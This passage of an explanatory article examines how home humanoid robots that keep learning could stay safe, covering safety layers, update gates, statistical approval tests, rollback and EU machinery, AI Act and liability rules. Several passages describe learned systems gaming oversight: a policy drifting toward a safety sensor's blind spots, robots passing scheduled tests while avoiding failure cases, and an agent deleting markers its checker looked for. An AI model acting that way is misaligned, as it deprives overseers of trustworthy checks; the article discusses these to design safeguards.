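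A rule can also stop applying too soon. If a robot wipes up paint and somebody interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth, the cloth may still be dirty when the next task begins. Tsai and colleagues want the restriction on using the cloth to last until the robot has evidence that the cloth is clean. The rule for the tea should likewise continue after the robot puts down the mug, because the mug stays dangerous until the tea cools. A camera may not show whether the tea is still hot, so the robot might need a heat sensor to know when it can stop guarding the mug.

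They also propose giving the robot its tasks and its safety rules through separate inputs, so that a request cannot rewrite a rule. The parents' praise for quick delivery would then affect how the robot carries tea but would not permit it to pass closer to the child. They leave open whether a model would still treat the two inputs differently after fine-tuning. A robot that learns at home would be safer if the rules were stored outside the learning part, along with the check on who may change them.

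### When stopping is dangerous

Many safety layers fall back on stopping, which can itself cause harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds. The controller didn't account for the water's movement, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With a controller that did, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

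The robot with the tea would face the same choice. If it had to brake half as hard to keep the tea in the mug, it would need 0.6 metres to stop, as it did with worn brakes. If the safety layer allowed only 0.35 metres, the robot would either hit the child or throw hot tea towards her. The layer therefore has to take into account what the robot is carrying and start braking earlier when the mug is full.

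A two-legged robot poses a further problem because it needs power to stay upright. Humanoids now weigh up to about 90 kg. Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, told the Wall Street Journal that if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you." Bhargava asks for a hardware switch that cuts power to the motors without depending on the internet or the robot's software. The switch would be useful if the robot were thrashing on the floor, but pressing it while the robot stands over a child could make it fall on her.

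Neura Robotics, a German company, designed its 80 kg humanoid to fall less dangerously. According to its founder, David Reger, a robot with a failed knee joint first tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. This should protect somebody standing a metre away, but perhaps not a toddler holding its leg. Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics there to keep the weight low. Its co-founder says the robot will not fall. Such a robot could brake and stay in place, but it couldn't climb stairs. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying the stability of humanoids and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

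To stop safely, a two-legged robot might have to take a last step, lower its body and put down the mug, using its legs and sense of balance throughout. The safe controller therefore can't be a simple brake, which makes it difficult to verify. It also has to take over from whatever posture the learned policy has reached, and a policy that has learned a faster walk may leave the robot in a posture from which nobody has tested the recovery. The continual checks that Mehmood and colleagues propose could help, since the layer would block any step from which it could not calculate a safe way to stop.

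Nvidia is building safety systems for humanoid robots, including a framework called Halos. Business Report, summarising a Bloomberg report, describes computers on the robot, sensors around it and software that continually assesses its surroundings, so that one system can override another that has misread the scene. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. This could give a safety layer useful information, such as that the mug is full, but a learning error might also reach the layer through any connection between the two. Halos also uses data from operating robots to improve them. If those improvements change the safety layer, the manufacturer has to verify it again.

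### Robot accidents in 2026

The incidents that made the news in 2026 give some idea of what a safety layer would have to handle, though none is known to have resulted from learning in a home.

Robots have hit children at two performances. On 21 March, a Unitree robot at a show in Shaanxi, China, approached the audience swinging its arms, spun round and hit a boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). In June, a humanoid demonstrating martial arts in Xinjiang hit a small child in the stomach with a spinning kick. DNA India's *कभी बच्चे की पिटाई, कभी सुसाइड* (2026) reports that the child was not seriously hurt. A safety layer that slowed the robot's limbs whenever a person was within reach would probably have prevented both injuries, if its sensors had detected the children in time.

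Other incidents show why people cannot rely on a remote control. In September, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the control out of his hand, as Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) reports. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, another lost its remote connection, fell on its back and kept thrashing, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off. An onboard Simplex monitor could have switched to the safe controller when the connection dropped.

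In Macau, a robot came up behind a woman of about 70 who was looking at her phone. It could not get past her, so it stopped, as most safety layers would have made it do. It still frightened her so badly that she went to hospital, which later discharged her.

On 22 October, part of a leg came off Unitree's new H2-X humanoid during a side flip. A safety layer that assumed two complete legs when calculating the robot's balance would have been wrong from that moment. At a conference the same day, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the company was also developing AI to let humanoid robots improve themselves.

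News reports and viral videos are poor evidence of how often robots hurt people, because they leave out the hours when nothing happens. They also often leave the cause uncertain. A humanoid in a Russian shop responded with kicks when a customer pushed it, and its programming, its sensors or a remote operator could have been responsible. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* (2026) raises the same doubt about a Unitree G1 that kicked a small drone out of its way at a robotics conference. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) attributes most documented cases to faults in software or calibration. Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid.

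### Learning behind a safety layer

The learning part and the layer also affect each other. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that a filter's corrections can put a learned policy in situations that its training demonstrations did not cover. For example, the layer might push the robot sideways to avoid the child and leave it in a corner where the policy was never trained to handle the mug. The paper's remedy is to train the policy on more varied demonstrations.

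Some filters depend on the policy they are supposed to limit. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention, a record of which parts of the image most influence it, to identify the object the robot intends to reach. It then removes that object from its list of obstacles, because a robot that had to avoid a mug could never pick it up. This is an efficient solution when the policy is frozen. If the policy kept learning and its attention shifted to a child while the filter was identifying the target, the filter might stop treating the child as an obstacle.

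A policy could also learn to exploit the layer's weaknesses without intending to. Suppose the parents reward speed, and the layer slows the robot whenever its sensor detects the child. A route behind the sofa, where the sensor detects her late, will then be faster on average, so the policy will learn to take it more often. The robot would spend more and more time where the layer works worst, even though the layer had not changed since it left the factory.

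The layer's records might show some of this. If the layer corrected the robot on 2 of 150 deliveries in the first month and on 30 of 150 in the twelfth, the policy has probably become less safe, and the manufacturer could investigate before anyone was hurt. A fall from 30 to 2 would be harder to interpret, because the robot might have learned either to keep its distance from the child or to approach her outside the sensor's range.

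## Checking each change before the robot uses it

With an update gate, the robot keeps its old policy until the new one proposed by its learning software passes a set of checks. A safety layer acts later, on the robot's movements, after learning has changed the policy behind them. The gate lets people refuse a change before it takes effect, whereas De Garis thought they could only watch what a self-modifying machine became.

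Nguyen and colleagues sort the possible checks into five layers. Suppose a month of praise for bringing tea quickly has led the robot to propose an update to its policy. Under the new policy, the robot would usually take the shortcut, which saves 20 seconds a trip but passes 70 centimetres from the child instead of 1 metre.

### One update through five layers

The easiest check to run limits how much a single update may change the robot, a limit engineers call a trust region. If the usual clearance may shrink by at most 5 centimetres a night, the gate rejects an update that shrinks it by 30. But it would accept 5-centimetre reductions on six successive nights, which add up to the same change, unless it also measured the distance from the factory version. Engineers often limit changes to the network's parameters instead, though a small change in those can sometimes alter behaviour a lot. The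 main benefit of a trust region is that a harmful change should be small enough for people to detect and reverse. Nguyen and colleagues would tighten the limit when the robot's uncertainty is high, such as after somebody replaces its gripper, and loosen it as the robot gains experience.

Some humanoids already work in a similar way. A method called CBF-RL builds a barrier function into training and discourages the policy from moving far from its original behaviour. A Unitree G1 trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a separate safety filter. Another G1 crossed a 20-centimetre-wide beam in all 20 attempts, using a learned component that adjusted the footholds chosen by a simple physics-based planner. That record gives 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 14% of the time. Both methods keep the learned behaviour close to something engineers understand, but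 neither robot was limiting its own nightly updates in a home.

An update that is small enough is then tested in a simulator or a world model, which can show, without anyone getting hurt, that a new way of walking makes the robot fall. These tools are improving quickly. GaussGym, a simulator, can build a realistic copy of a room from an iPhone scan and runs more than 100,000 steps per second. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is about 120,000 one-minute tea deliveries an hour. DreamDojo, a world model trained on 44,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, can evaluate robot policies at almost 11 frames per second. A robot walking at 1 metre per second moves about 9 centimetres between those frames.

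The trial won't reveal dangers that the model gets wrong. If the simulated child sits still when a real one would move, the shortcut will look safe. Nguyen and colleagues note that an error in a learned model may produce no sign of failure in the real world, so a high-confidence but mistaken update can reach the robot undetected. Practising a skill in simulation, as TTT-Parkour does, is also easier than showing that the skill is safe around a toddler.

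The third layer tests protected skills, the behaviours needed for safety that no update may make worse. For this robot they might include stopping for the child, keeping a full mug upright and turning off a burner. This check would catch a forgotten burner even if the average score had risen. It would also catch the shortcut, but only if somebody had listed "keep 1 metre from a child while carrying a hot drink", because it misses any skill that nobody listed. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that enforces such a check, and they consider it largely an open problem.

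An update that passes these tests could still serve the wrong purpose, so the fourth layer compares it with what the user wants. This comparison matters most when the robot has written its own reward, because nobody may have read it. If the reward counts only cups delivered per hour, a person or another program could notice that it ignores the child. The robot could also ask the parents to choose between two routes. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possible sets of preferences. The parents may also choose badly, for example if they don't know how likely a spill is. The survey's account of this layer names no humanoid that checks its own updates this way.

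Finally, people need to be able to pause the robot's learning, restore an earlier version and block all updates to some parts, such as a tested walking controller. This is the only layer that still works after the robot has adopted a change, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem. Software could help detect problems. ShieldAgent, a program that supervises other software agents, turns written policies into rules it can check, and it detected 90.1% of violations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a humanoid version could check proposed updates as well as actions, though at the same detection rate it would miss about one violation in ten.

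### No worse than which version?

Measurements vary by chance, so a gate that requires each update to be "no worse" usually has to allow a small margin. If it compares each update only with the version before, small losses within that margin can add up. Researchers who compare new drugs with existing ones call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem for medical software that learns, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated a diagnostic program with two measures of accuracy and a margin of 5 percentage points on each. Every proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each version looked acceptable compared with the previous one, yet both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates. If a home robot's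 protected skills declined at that rate and every update passed, each skill would fall by 32.5 points after 52 weekly updates.

Comparing every update with the factory version instead would stop the robot from falling far below its original standard. But if the robot had improved a lot since then, updates could undo nearly all of that improvement and still pass the gate. When the simulated proposals alternately improved and declined, this policy did about as badly as approving everything. The policies that controlled bio-creep compared each candidate with all the versions approved so far.

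*SNPL* (2025) gives a statistical form of the protected-skill check. Its method returns a new policy only if it can ensure that every "guardrail" outcome stays above a chosen share of its current value. Suppose the robot now stops for the child in 99% of test scenarios, and the manufacturer sets the share at 98%. The manufacturer must then show that the new version stops in at least 97% of them. For this skill, a manufacturer would probably want a far narrower margin and would need many more tests to confirm it.

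The list of protected skills should also specify results, such as keeping a mug upright, rather than methods. A robot with a new gripper has to change how tightly it holds the mug, and a check that protected the old grip would block that change.

### Accepting a change only with enough evidence

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed a general way to make such decisions in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user chooses a minimum level of performance and a small probability, δ, such as 5%. The algorithm guarantees that its chance of returning a policy below the minimum is at most δ. The researchers tested it on a small grid of squares, a standard simulated car problem and digital marketing, none of which involved a robot.

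Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to other kinds of learning in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, and published a later version in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function, g, that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable. If the algorithm a learns from data D, it must satisfy

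Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For the robot with the tea, g could be the rate of spills near the child under the new policy minus the rate under the old one. The condition then requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's answer does not raise the spill rate.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the method to language models, sets out the usual procedure:

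1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose the most promising candidate.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The algorithm can often do this with records of the old policy's behaviour, before anyone tries the new one. A common technique weights each record by how much more often the new policy would act that way. If the robot now takes the shortcut on one trip in ten and would take it on nine in ten after the update, each recorded shortcut counts nine times.

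Suppose the robot makes 1,825 deliveries in a year, about 180 of them by the shortcut, and never spills anything. By the zero-failure rule used for factory tests, 180 clean trips show only that the shortcut leads to a spill on less than about 1.7% of trips. The long way has no such risk, so the algorithm cannot show that the update is at least as safe, and the robot keeps its old behavior.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the insulin dose before meals but was not allowed to make dangerously low blood sugar more common. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed doses that made it more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such doses in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements using three to six months of data.

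The guarantee covers only the harm written into g. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not give machines human values or prevent harms that the user never considered. It can therefore help with injuries and listed semantic hazards, but it offers little for friendliness in the third sense. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it produces, but cannot regulate one that another algorithm has already trained. This would make it less useful to a manufacturer that buys its robot's main model from another company.

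### Fifty-two updates a year

A check that is reliable enough for one update can be very unreliable over a year of updates. Suppose the manufacturer has 300 protected scenarios and accepts an update only if the robot passes them all. A perfect score shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in scenarios of this kind is below 1%. An update with a failure rate just above 1% still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

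If the robot proposes an update like that every week, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

This is a worst case, and most updates will presumably be better. But the manufacturer cannot assume so, because the purpose of the gate is to find the updates that aren't.

The tests may not be independent either, because they often reuse data. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2015 paper's misstatement of the risk for repeated updates. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting a bad policy is at most k × δ, or 1 if that is smaller. With 52 rounds and δ at 5%, k × δ is 2.6, so the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee.

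The remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the updates. A total of 5% for the year allows each of the 52 weekly checks an error rate of only 5% / 52, or about 0.1%. The table shows how many scenarios the robot must then pass, with no failures, to keep the same 1% limit.

| Updates in the year | Error allowed for each check | Clean scenarios needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 300 |
| 12 | 0.42% | 550 |
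| 52 | 0.096% | 700 |
| 365 | 0.014% | 890 |

Each check needs only about three times as many scenarios when the robot updates nightly as when it updates once a year. The 1% limit on failures is a larger problem, because a robot that met such a situation five times a day and failed 1% of the time would fail about once every 20 days. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would require about 7 million scenarios without a failure for every weekly update.

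These scenarios also have to be new to the robot. If it practises on the same 700 every week, it may learn to pass only those. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) studied this problem in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, using software agents that answered questions and wrote code. When the agents accepted any update that scored higher on a fixed set of problems, 45.59% of the accepted updates made them worse on average. The paper's own test for accepting updates requires stronger evidence and corrects for reused problems, and it reduced the share to 2.78%. That is a good result for software, but a single bad update to a home robot could hurt a family.

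Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead limit the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, they replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and cap the total chance of such an error, over all updates, at δ. The k-th test is allowed an error chance of δ / (k × (k + 1)). If δ is 5%, the first test is allowed 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.05%, and the sum never exceeds 5% even if the updates continue forever.

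One of their experiments, with an image classifier, shows why a fresh test matters. The first proposed update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but that gain disappeared in the fresh comparisons. The new version was right and the old one wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, so the gate rejected the update.

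Strict gates also require more testing and can make good updates harder to accept. In a simulated task with 40 rounds of changes, a quick screening test let through at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of runs. The lifetime budget let through none in 2,000 runs, but needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary test at 5% for each update also made no errors there, and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. Good updates become harder to accept as the budget runs down. In another calculation, the chance of accepting a certain modest improvement fell from 28.7% under a single 5% test to 4.6% at the budget's tenth test, with the same amount of evidence. Feng and colleagues call the extreme form of this problem "alpha-death", after the statistical symbol for the permitted error. They avoid it by counting bad approvals only over a limited period.

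None of these guarantees holds if the tests stop representing the conditions the robot faces. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same source throughout. A toddler who crawls in January may be climbing chairs by summer, and scenarios with a crawling child will then be a poor measure of the danger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their result does not rule out rare catastrophic losses, so an update could improve the average and still make the worst accident more likely.

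Their guarantee also requires keeping the test, the test data and the record of the remaining error budget in a part of the system that updates cannot rewrite. This protection should prevent changes like the one made by an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which removed the markers that its checker looked for. The record must also survive a restart, or the robot could use the same 5% error budget repeatedly.

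### On the robot or at the manufacturer

A robot that ran all these scenarios itself to check its updates could use its records of the actual living room, and the family's videos would never need to leave the house. But the robot has limited computing power, memory and battery life, and Nguyen and colleagues consider the problem of running the whole process on board for years unsolved.

A manufacturer has larger computers, real test robots and engineers who can investigate a strange result, so checking one update for the whole fleet is manageable. If 1,000 robots each learn separately every night, the manufacturer has to check 365,000 versions a year with 890 scenarios each, or about 325 million trials. Those trials would take one machine about 113 days at the simulator speed estimated above, or one real robot over 600 years at a minute a trial. Separate checks on so many robots are therefore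 likely to depend almost entirely on simulation.

The risk also adds up across homes. If each robot has its own yearly budget of 5%, up to 50 of the 1,000 robots could be expected to accept a bad update in a year.

It seems sensible for the manufacturer to check the shared model thoroughly, and for each robot to then check that the model still works with what it has learned locally. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that new parameters need validation before release, and that releasing them does not by itself activate them on a robot. A robot could therefore download an update and keep using the old version until the new one passes a local check.

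### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A manufacturer can limit the damage from a mistaken approval by sending a fleet update to 10 of its 1,000 homes first. If the robot in each of those homes delivers tea five times a day, the ten robots make 350 deliveries in a week. If the update causes a spill in one delivery in 100, there is about a 97% chance of at least one spill that week, in which case the other 990 homes never receive the update. If it causes a spill in one delivery in 10,000, the chance is about 3%. The manufacturer would then probably release the update to all 1,000 homes, where it would cause three or four spills a week.

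Staged release therefore catches common faults much better than rare ones. It also uses the first families as testers, so they should know this and agree to it. Choosing only homes without children would protect children during the test but provide no evidence about how the robot behaves around them. The method does not work for an update that one robot has learned on its own, because no other robot has the same version.

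The manufacturer has to keep monitoring the robot after release. Nguyen and colleagues propose recording a safety-regression rate, the share of update periods in which the robot broke one of its protected limits. A robot that broke a limit in 3 of 52 weekly periods would have a rate of about 5.8%. They want robots to log this continuously, because a robot can do well on scheduled tests while avoiding the situations in which it fails. The log should also record what each update changed, so engineers can trace a new fault to its cause.

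If monitoring reveals a problem, the robot can be restored to an earlier version, which engineers call rollback. The saved copy has to contain everything that affects behaviour, including the robot's notes, skills and plans as well as its policy. For example, restoring only the policy would leave in place a note that the shortcut earns praise. The robot would also relearn the shortcut if the parents kept rewarding speed, so somebody has to correct the cause before learning resumes.

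When a robot returns to a saved version, it should usually keep its current body model. If the brakes have worn since that version was saved, the old body model would restore an outdated estimate that the robot can stop in 0.75 metres. The robot also should not switch versions halfway through a delivery, because the old policy may not be able to handle a mug that the new one has just picked up.

Rolling back an update changes only the robot's software. It does not repair a broken mug or heal a scald, and the child may remain afraid of the robot. Wu and colleagues point out that even in ordinary machine learning, restoring a saved version may not recover resources already spent. In a home, the first sign of a bad update may be the injury that checking the update was supposed to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues describe a physical defence called SafeFall, a controller that predicts when a fall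 is unavoidable and makes the robot land less violently. Researchers tested it by pulling a full-size humanoid over with ropes at 3 metres per second. SafeFall is designed to protect the robot's vulnerable parts, so it might not help a child underneath.

### Freezing the model between releases

The manufacturer could avoid most of these difficulties by freezing the model in every home and testing each new release as if it were a new product. Every robot would run the same software, and a year of praise would not change how a robot carried tea. This would protect all three kinds of friendliness from unwanted learning, but it would also preserve any fault the original tests missed.

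If each release had to pass the 125-day test with 1,000 robots, and the manufacturer tested releases one after another, it could issue about three a year. An urgent correction would have to wait or go out with weaker evidence.

In the meantime, the robot cannot adapt, so it will keep bringing Grandmother's tea at the wrong time and cannot learn to compensate for a sticking elbow. Some results suggest that this could be a serious limitation. EVOLVE-VLA, a method that lets a robot policy keep learning during use, succeeded in 20.8% of attempts at tasks it had not trained for, while a policy that had only learned from examples beforehand never succeeded. But that success rate is still too low to be much use to a family, and a manufacturer could train the robot for many of those tasks before the next release.

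Freezing can also allow simple changes. The family could set the time for tea, and the robot could store the location of the mugs, without changing how it moves. Engineers would still have to restrict what it stored, because free-form notes alone made a coding agent with a frozen model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A list that accepts only times and places is much easier to check than free-form notes.

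For now, it is better to freeze the policy for carrying hot drinks near a toddler. Letting that policy learn at home would require a reliable check of protected skills, which no known humanoid has, and the shortcut saves only 20 seconds. Learning at home could be worth the risk for folding towels, where a bad update would do little harm and the robot might learn a good deal from the family's own cupboards.

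## What law and standards require when a robot changes

Law also limits what a manufacturer may let its robot learn around a toddler. Safety rules set conditions for selling the robot, and liability rules determine who pays if it scalds the child. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules for machines that change after sale, but most do not apply yet, and they may not cover a robot built only for homes.

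### Whether a home robot is machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It defines machinery roughly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system, and a humanoid fits that definition. But the regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so a home humanoid with Wi-Fi is excluded if it counts as a "household appliance", a term the regulation does not define.

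The EU recognised the European version of ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which has a similar exclusion. This suggests that at least some robots that help people at home can count as machinery despite such an exclusion.

If the robot is an appliance, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation still requires manufacturers to make it safe and to consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The machinery rules are much more specific. They would set detailed limits on what a factory robot arm may learn, but those limits would not cover a robot classed as an appliance, even one used near a toddler.

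### What the robot may learn

If the authorities treat the robot with the tea as machinery, the European Union's machinery regulation allows it to learn after sale under certain conditions. Before selling it, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the robot's intended "self-evolving behaviour". For example, the manufacturer would have to consider that praise might teach the robot to hurry.

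The manufacturer must also set the limits of the robot's safety functions as part of this assessment. Neither the robot nor its users may make changes to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

If the manufacturer has set a 1-metre clearance around children as one of these limits, the robot's software has to block the update that would bring it within 70 centimetres of the child. If the clearance is only a learned behaviour, the update may not count as a change to "settings or rules", because it is spread through millions of parameters. A regulator would probably still object, since the regulation separately requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations.

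The regulation does not set an acceptable probability of harm. It bans changes that "could" lead to a hazard, but test runs without failures show only that failures are probably rare. A manufacturer could comply more easily by putting the limits in a fixed safety layer. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the regulation requires only that the design come as close as possible.

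Some of the general requirements also suit this robot. The machine must not drop or eject anything it holds, including the mug. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could lower itself before its motors lose power. Losing a wireless connection must not lead to a hazard, but it did in Beijing, where the robot fell and kept thrashing.

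The robot must also keep a log of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years, and data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems for one year. These records would help investigators find out which version was running when the tea spilled, but they do not show that anyone tested that version.

### Who has to check it

In the European Union, manufacturers assess the safety of most machines themselves. But if a machine contains systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirms in draft minutes from April that manufacturers cannot avoid this outside assessment by following a standard.

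The requirement therefore depends on which part of the robot learns.

| Design of the robot | Outside assessment |
|---|---|
| The policy learns, and a built-in program without machine learning keeps people safe | Probably not required |
| The safety layer itself keeps learning | Required |
| The safety layer uses a learned model, frozen before sale | Unclear |

The first row gives manufacturers a reason to separate safety from learning, as engineers also recommend. But it also lets a policy learn every night without any outside body ever examining it, as long as the manufacturer does not rely on that policy for safety.

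The third row is uncertain because, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that learn after sale, or also those that finished learning beforehand. The Commission is preparing a guide, but it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a progress report from November 2026, lists four approved chapters. In October, three months before the regulation applies, the guide's editors had still not fully agreed on the drafts on AI safety functions.

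When an assessment is required, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) advise notified bodies to assess only the embedded learning system, not the complete machine. A notified body could therefore approve the software that detects a child without checking whether the brakes can stop the robot in time. The manufacturer would remain responsible for the brakes.

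The usual procedure is type examination, in which the notified body examines a design and issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. If the manufacturer later changes the design in a way that might affect safety, it normally has to get the notified body's approval again. This could work for a few fleet updates a year. But if each robot's safety layer learned separately every night, no robot would match the certified type after the first night.

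The regulation also allows unit verification, in which the notified body examines each machine individually. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 1,000 examinations, and the results would be out of date the next day as the robots kept learning. The remaining option is full quality assurance, in which the notified body approves the manufacturer's system for designing and testing its products. This seems to suit a frequently changing robot better because the body could examine the procedure for checking updates, though it would still need evidence that the procedure works.

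### Who is responsible for a learned change

Under the European Union's machinery rules, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again. Private owners who modify their machines for their own use are exempt, so the parents would not take on those duties by praising quick delivery, however much their praise changed the robot.

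A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The shortcut increases the risk of a scald, but it might not count as substantial because an engineer could correct it by restoring the old route, without adding a guard. A faster walk that made the robot more likely to fall could count.

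The rule also covers only modifications made by "a natural or legal person", and a robot is neither. The authorities would most likely hold the manufacturer responsible for the result of the learning, because it designed the learning procedure. The manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall a robot that it has reason to believe breaks the rules. The authorities can also order a recall of a robot that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous. This duty and this power apply whether or not the learning was a modification.

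### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers systems that keep learning, because its definition of an AI system includes those that adapt after deployment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

As adopted in 2024, the Act has two provisions for high-risk systems that learn after sale. Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it does later. Under Article 43, a change is not a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documents.

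In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in other products start on the same date, postponed from August 2027. The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately start on 2 December 2027.

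*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published by Social Europe, attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and criticises it for leaving a gap in safety rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* instead says the protection has been relocated. If the Commission writes the new requirements on time, they will cover machines from the date the AI Act's rules would have applied anyway, which is a year later than first planned. If the Commission is late, there will be a real gap, although the Machinery Regulation's own limits on learning will already apply.

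The Commission has to reflect Article 15 of the AI Act in the new requirements, so the rule on feedback loops should carry over, along with duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. But Article 43, which contains the AI Act's exception for planned changes, is not on the list of provisions the Commission must reflect, so the new requirements may leave that exception out. The Machinery Regulation has its own exception for changes "foreseen or planned" by the manufacturer, but it does not require the plan to be part of the initial assessment, as the AI Act does.

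It is also uncertain whether the tea-carrying policy would count as a safety component under the AI Act. According to the European Union's 2026 text, a system intended only for convenience or better performance has no safety function, and bringing tea is a convenience. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and the policy could endanger a child if it failed while the robot was carrying scalding tea nearby.

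### Who pays for a scald

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

A court judging whether the robot was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

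Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The maker of a robot that learned a dangerous shortcut in its sixth month could have used this defence. The new directive removes it where the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer might still argue that learning inside a family's home was outside its control, even though it designed and installed the learning procedure.

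The family may have trouble obtaining evidence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. They can presume a defect if it refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the Machinery Regulation requires the robot to keep data on its safety decisions for only one year, and only so that authorities can check that it complies. A family that sued two years after a scald might find that the most useful records no longer existed.

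Liability gives the manufacturer a reason to look for risks that no single family can see, although it does not verify the robot. If 1,000 robots always took the shortcut, their manufacturer would face about 180 scalds in a year, while any one family would probably see none.

### Robot standards

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they can affect what manufacturers have to prove. In the EU, a machine that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

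ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the closest international standard to the example. It covers robots that fetch and carry for people, physically assist them, or transport them. It deals with hazards such as collisions, instability, batteries and wrong decisions by the robot. It predates the large learned policies that robots now use and does not set out how to reapprove a policy after every night's learning. ISO has drafted a revision that widens the standard to service robots in general.

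ISO's other project, the stability standard expected by mid-2028, focuses on industrial robots. A manufacturer could use the standard's tests for a home robot, but would have to add tests for situations such as a toddler pulling on the robot's leg.

UL 3300, a North American standard, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including consumer models. It is mainly useful for hazards such as fire, electric shock and moving parts. If the robot were certified to UL 3300, the family would have good reason to trust its battery, but little evidence about where it will put a hot mug after a year of learning.

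### China and the United States

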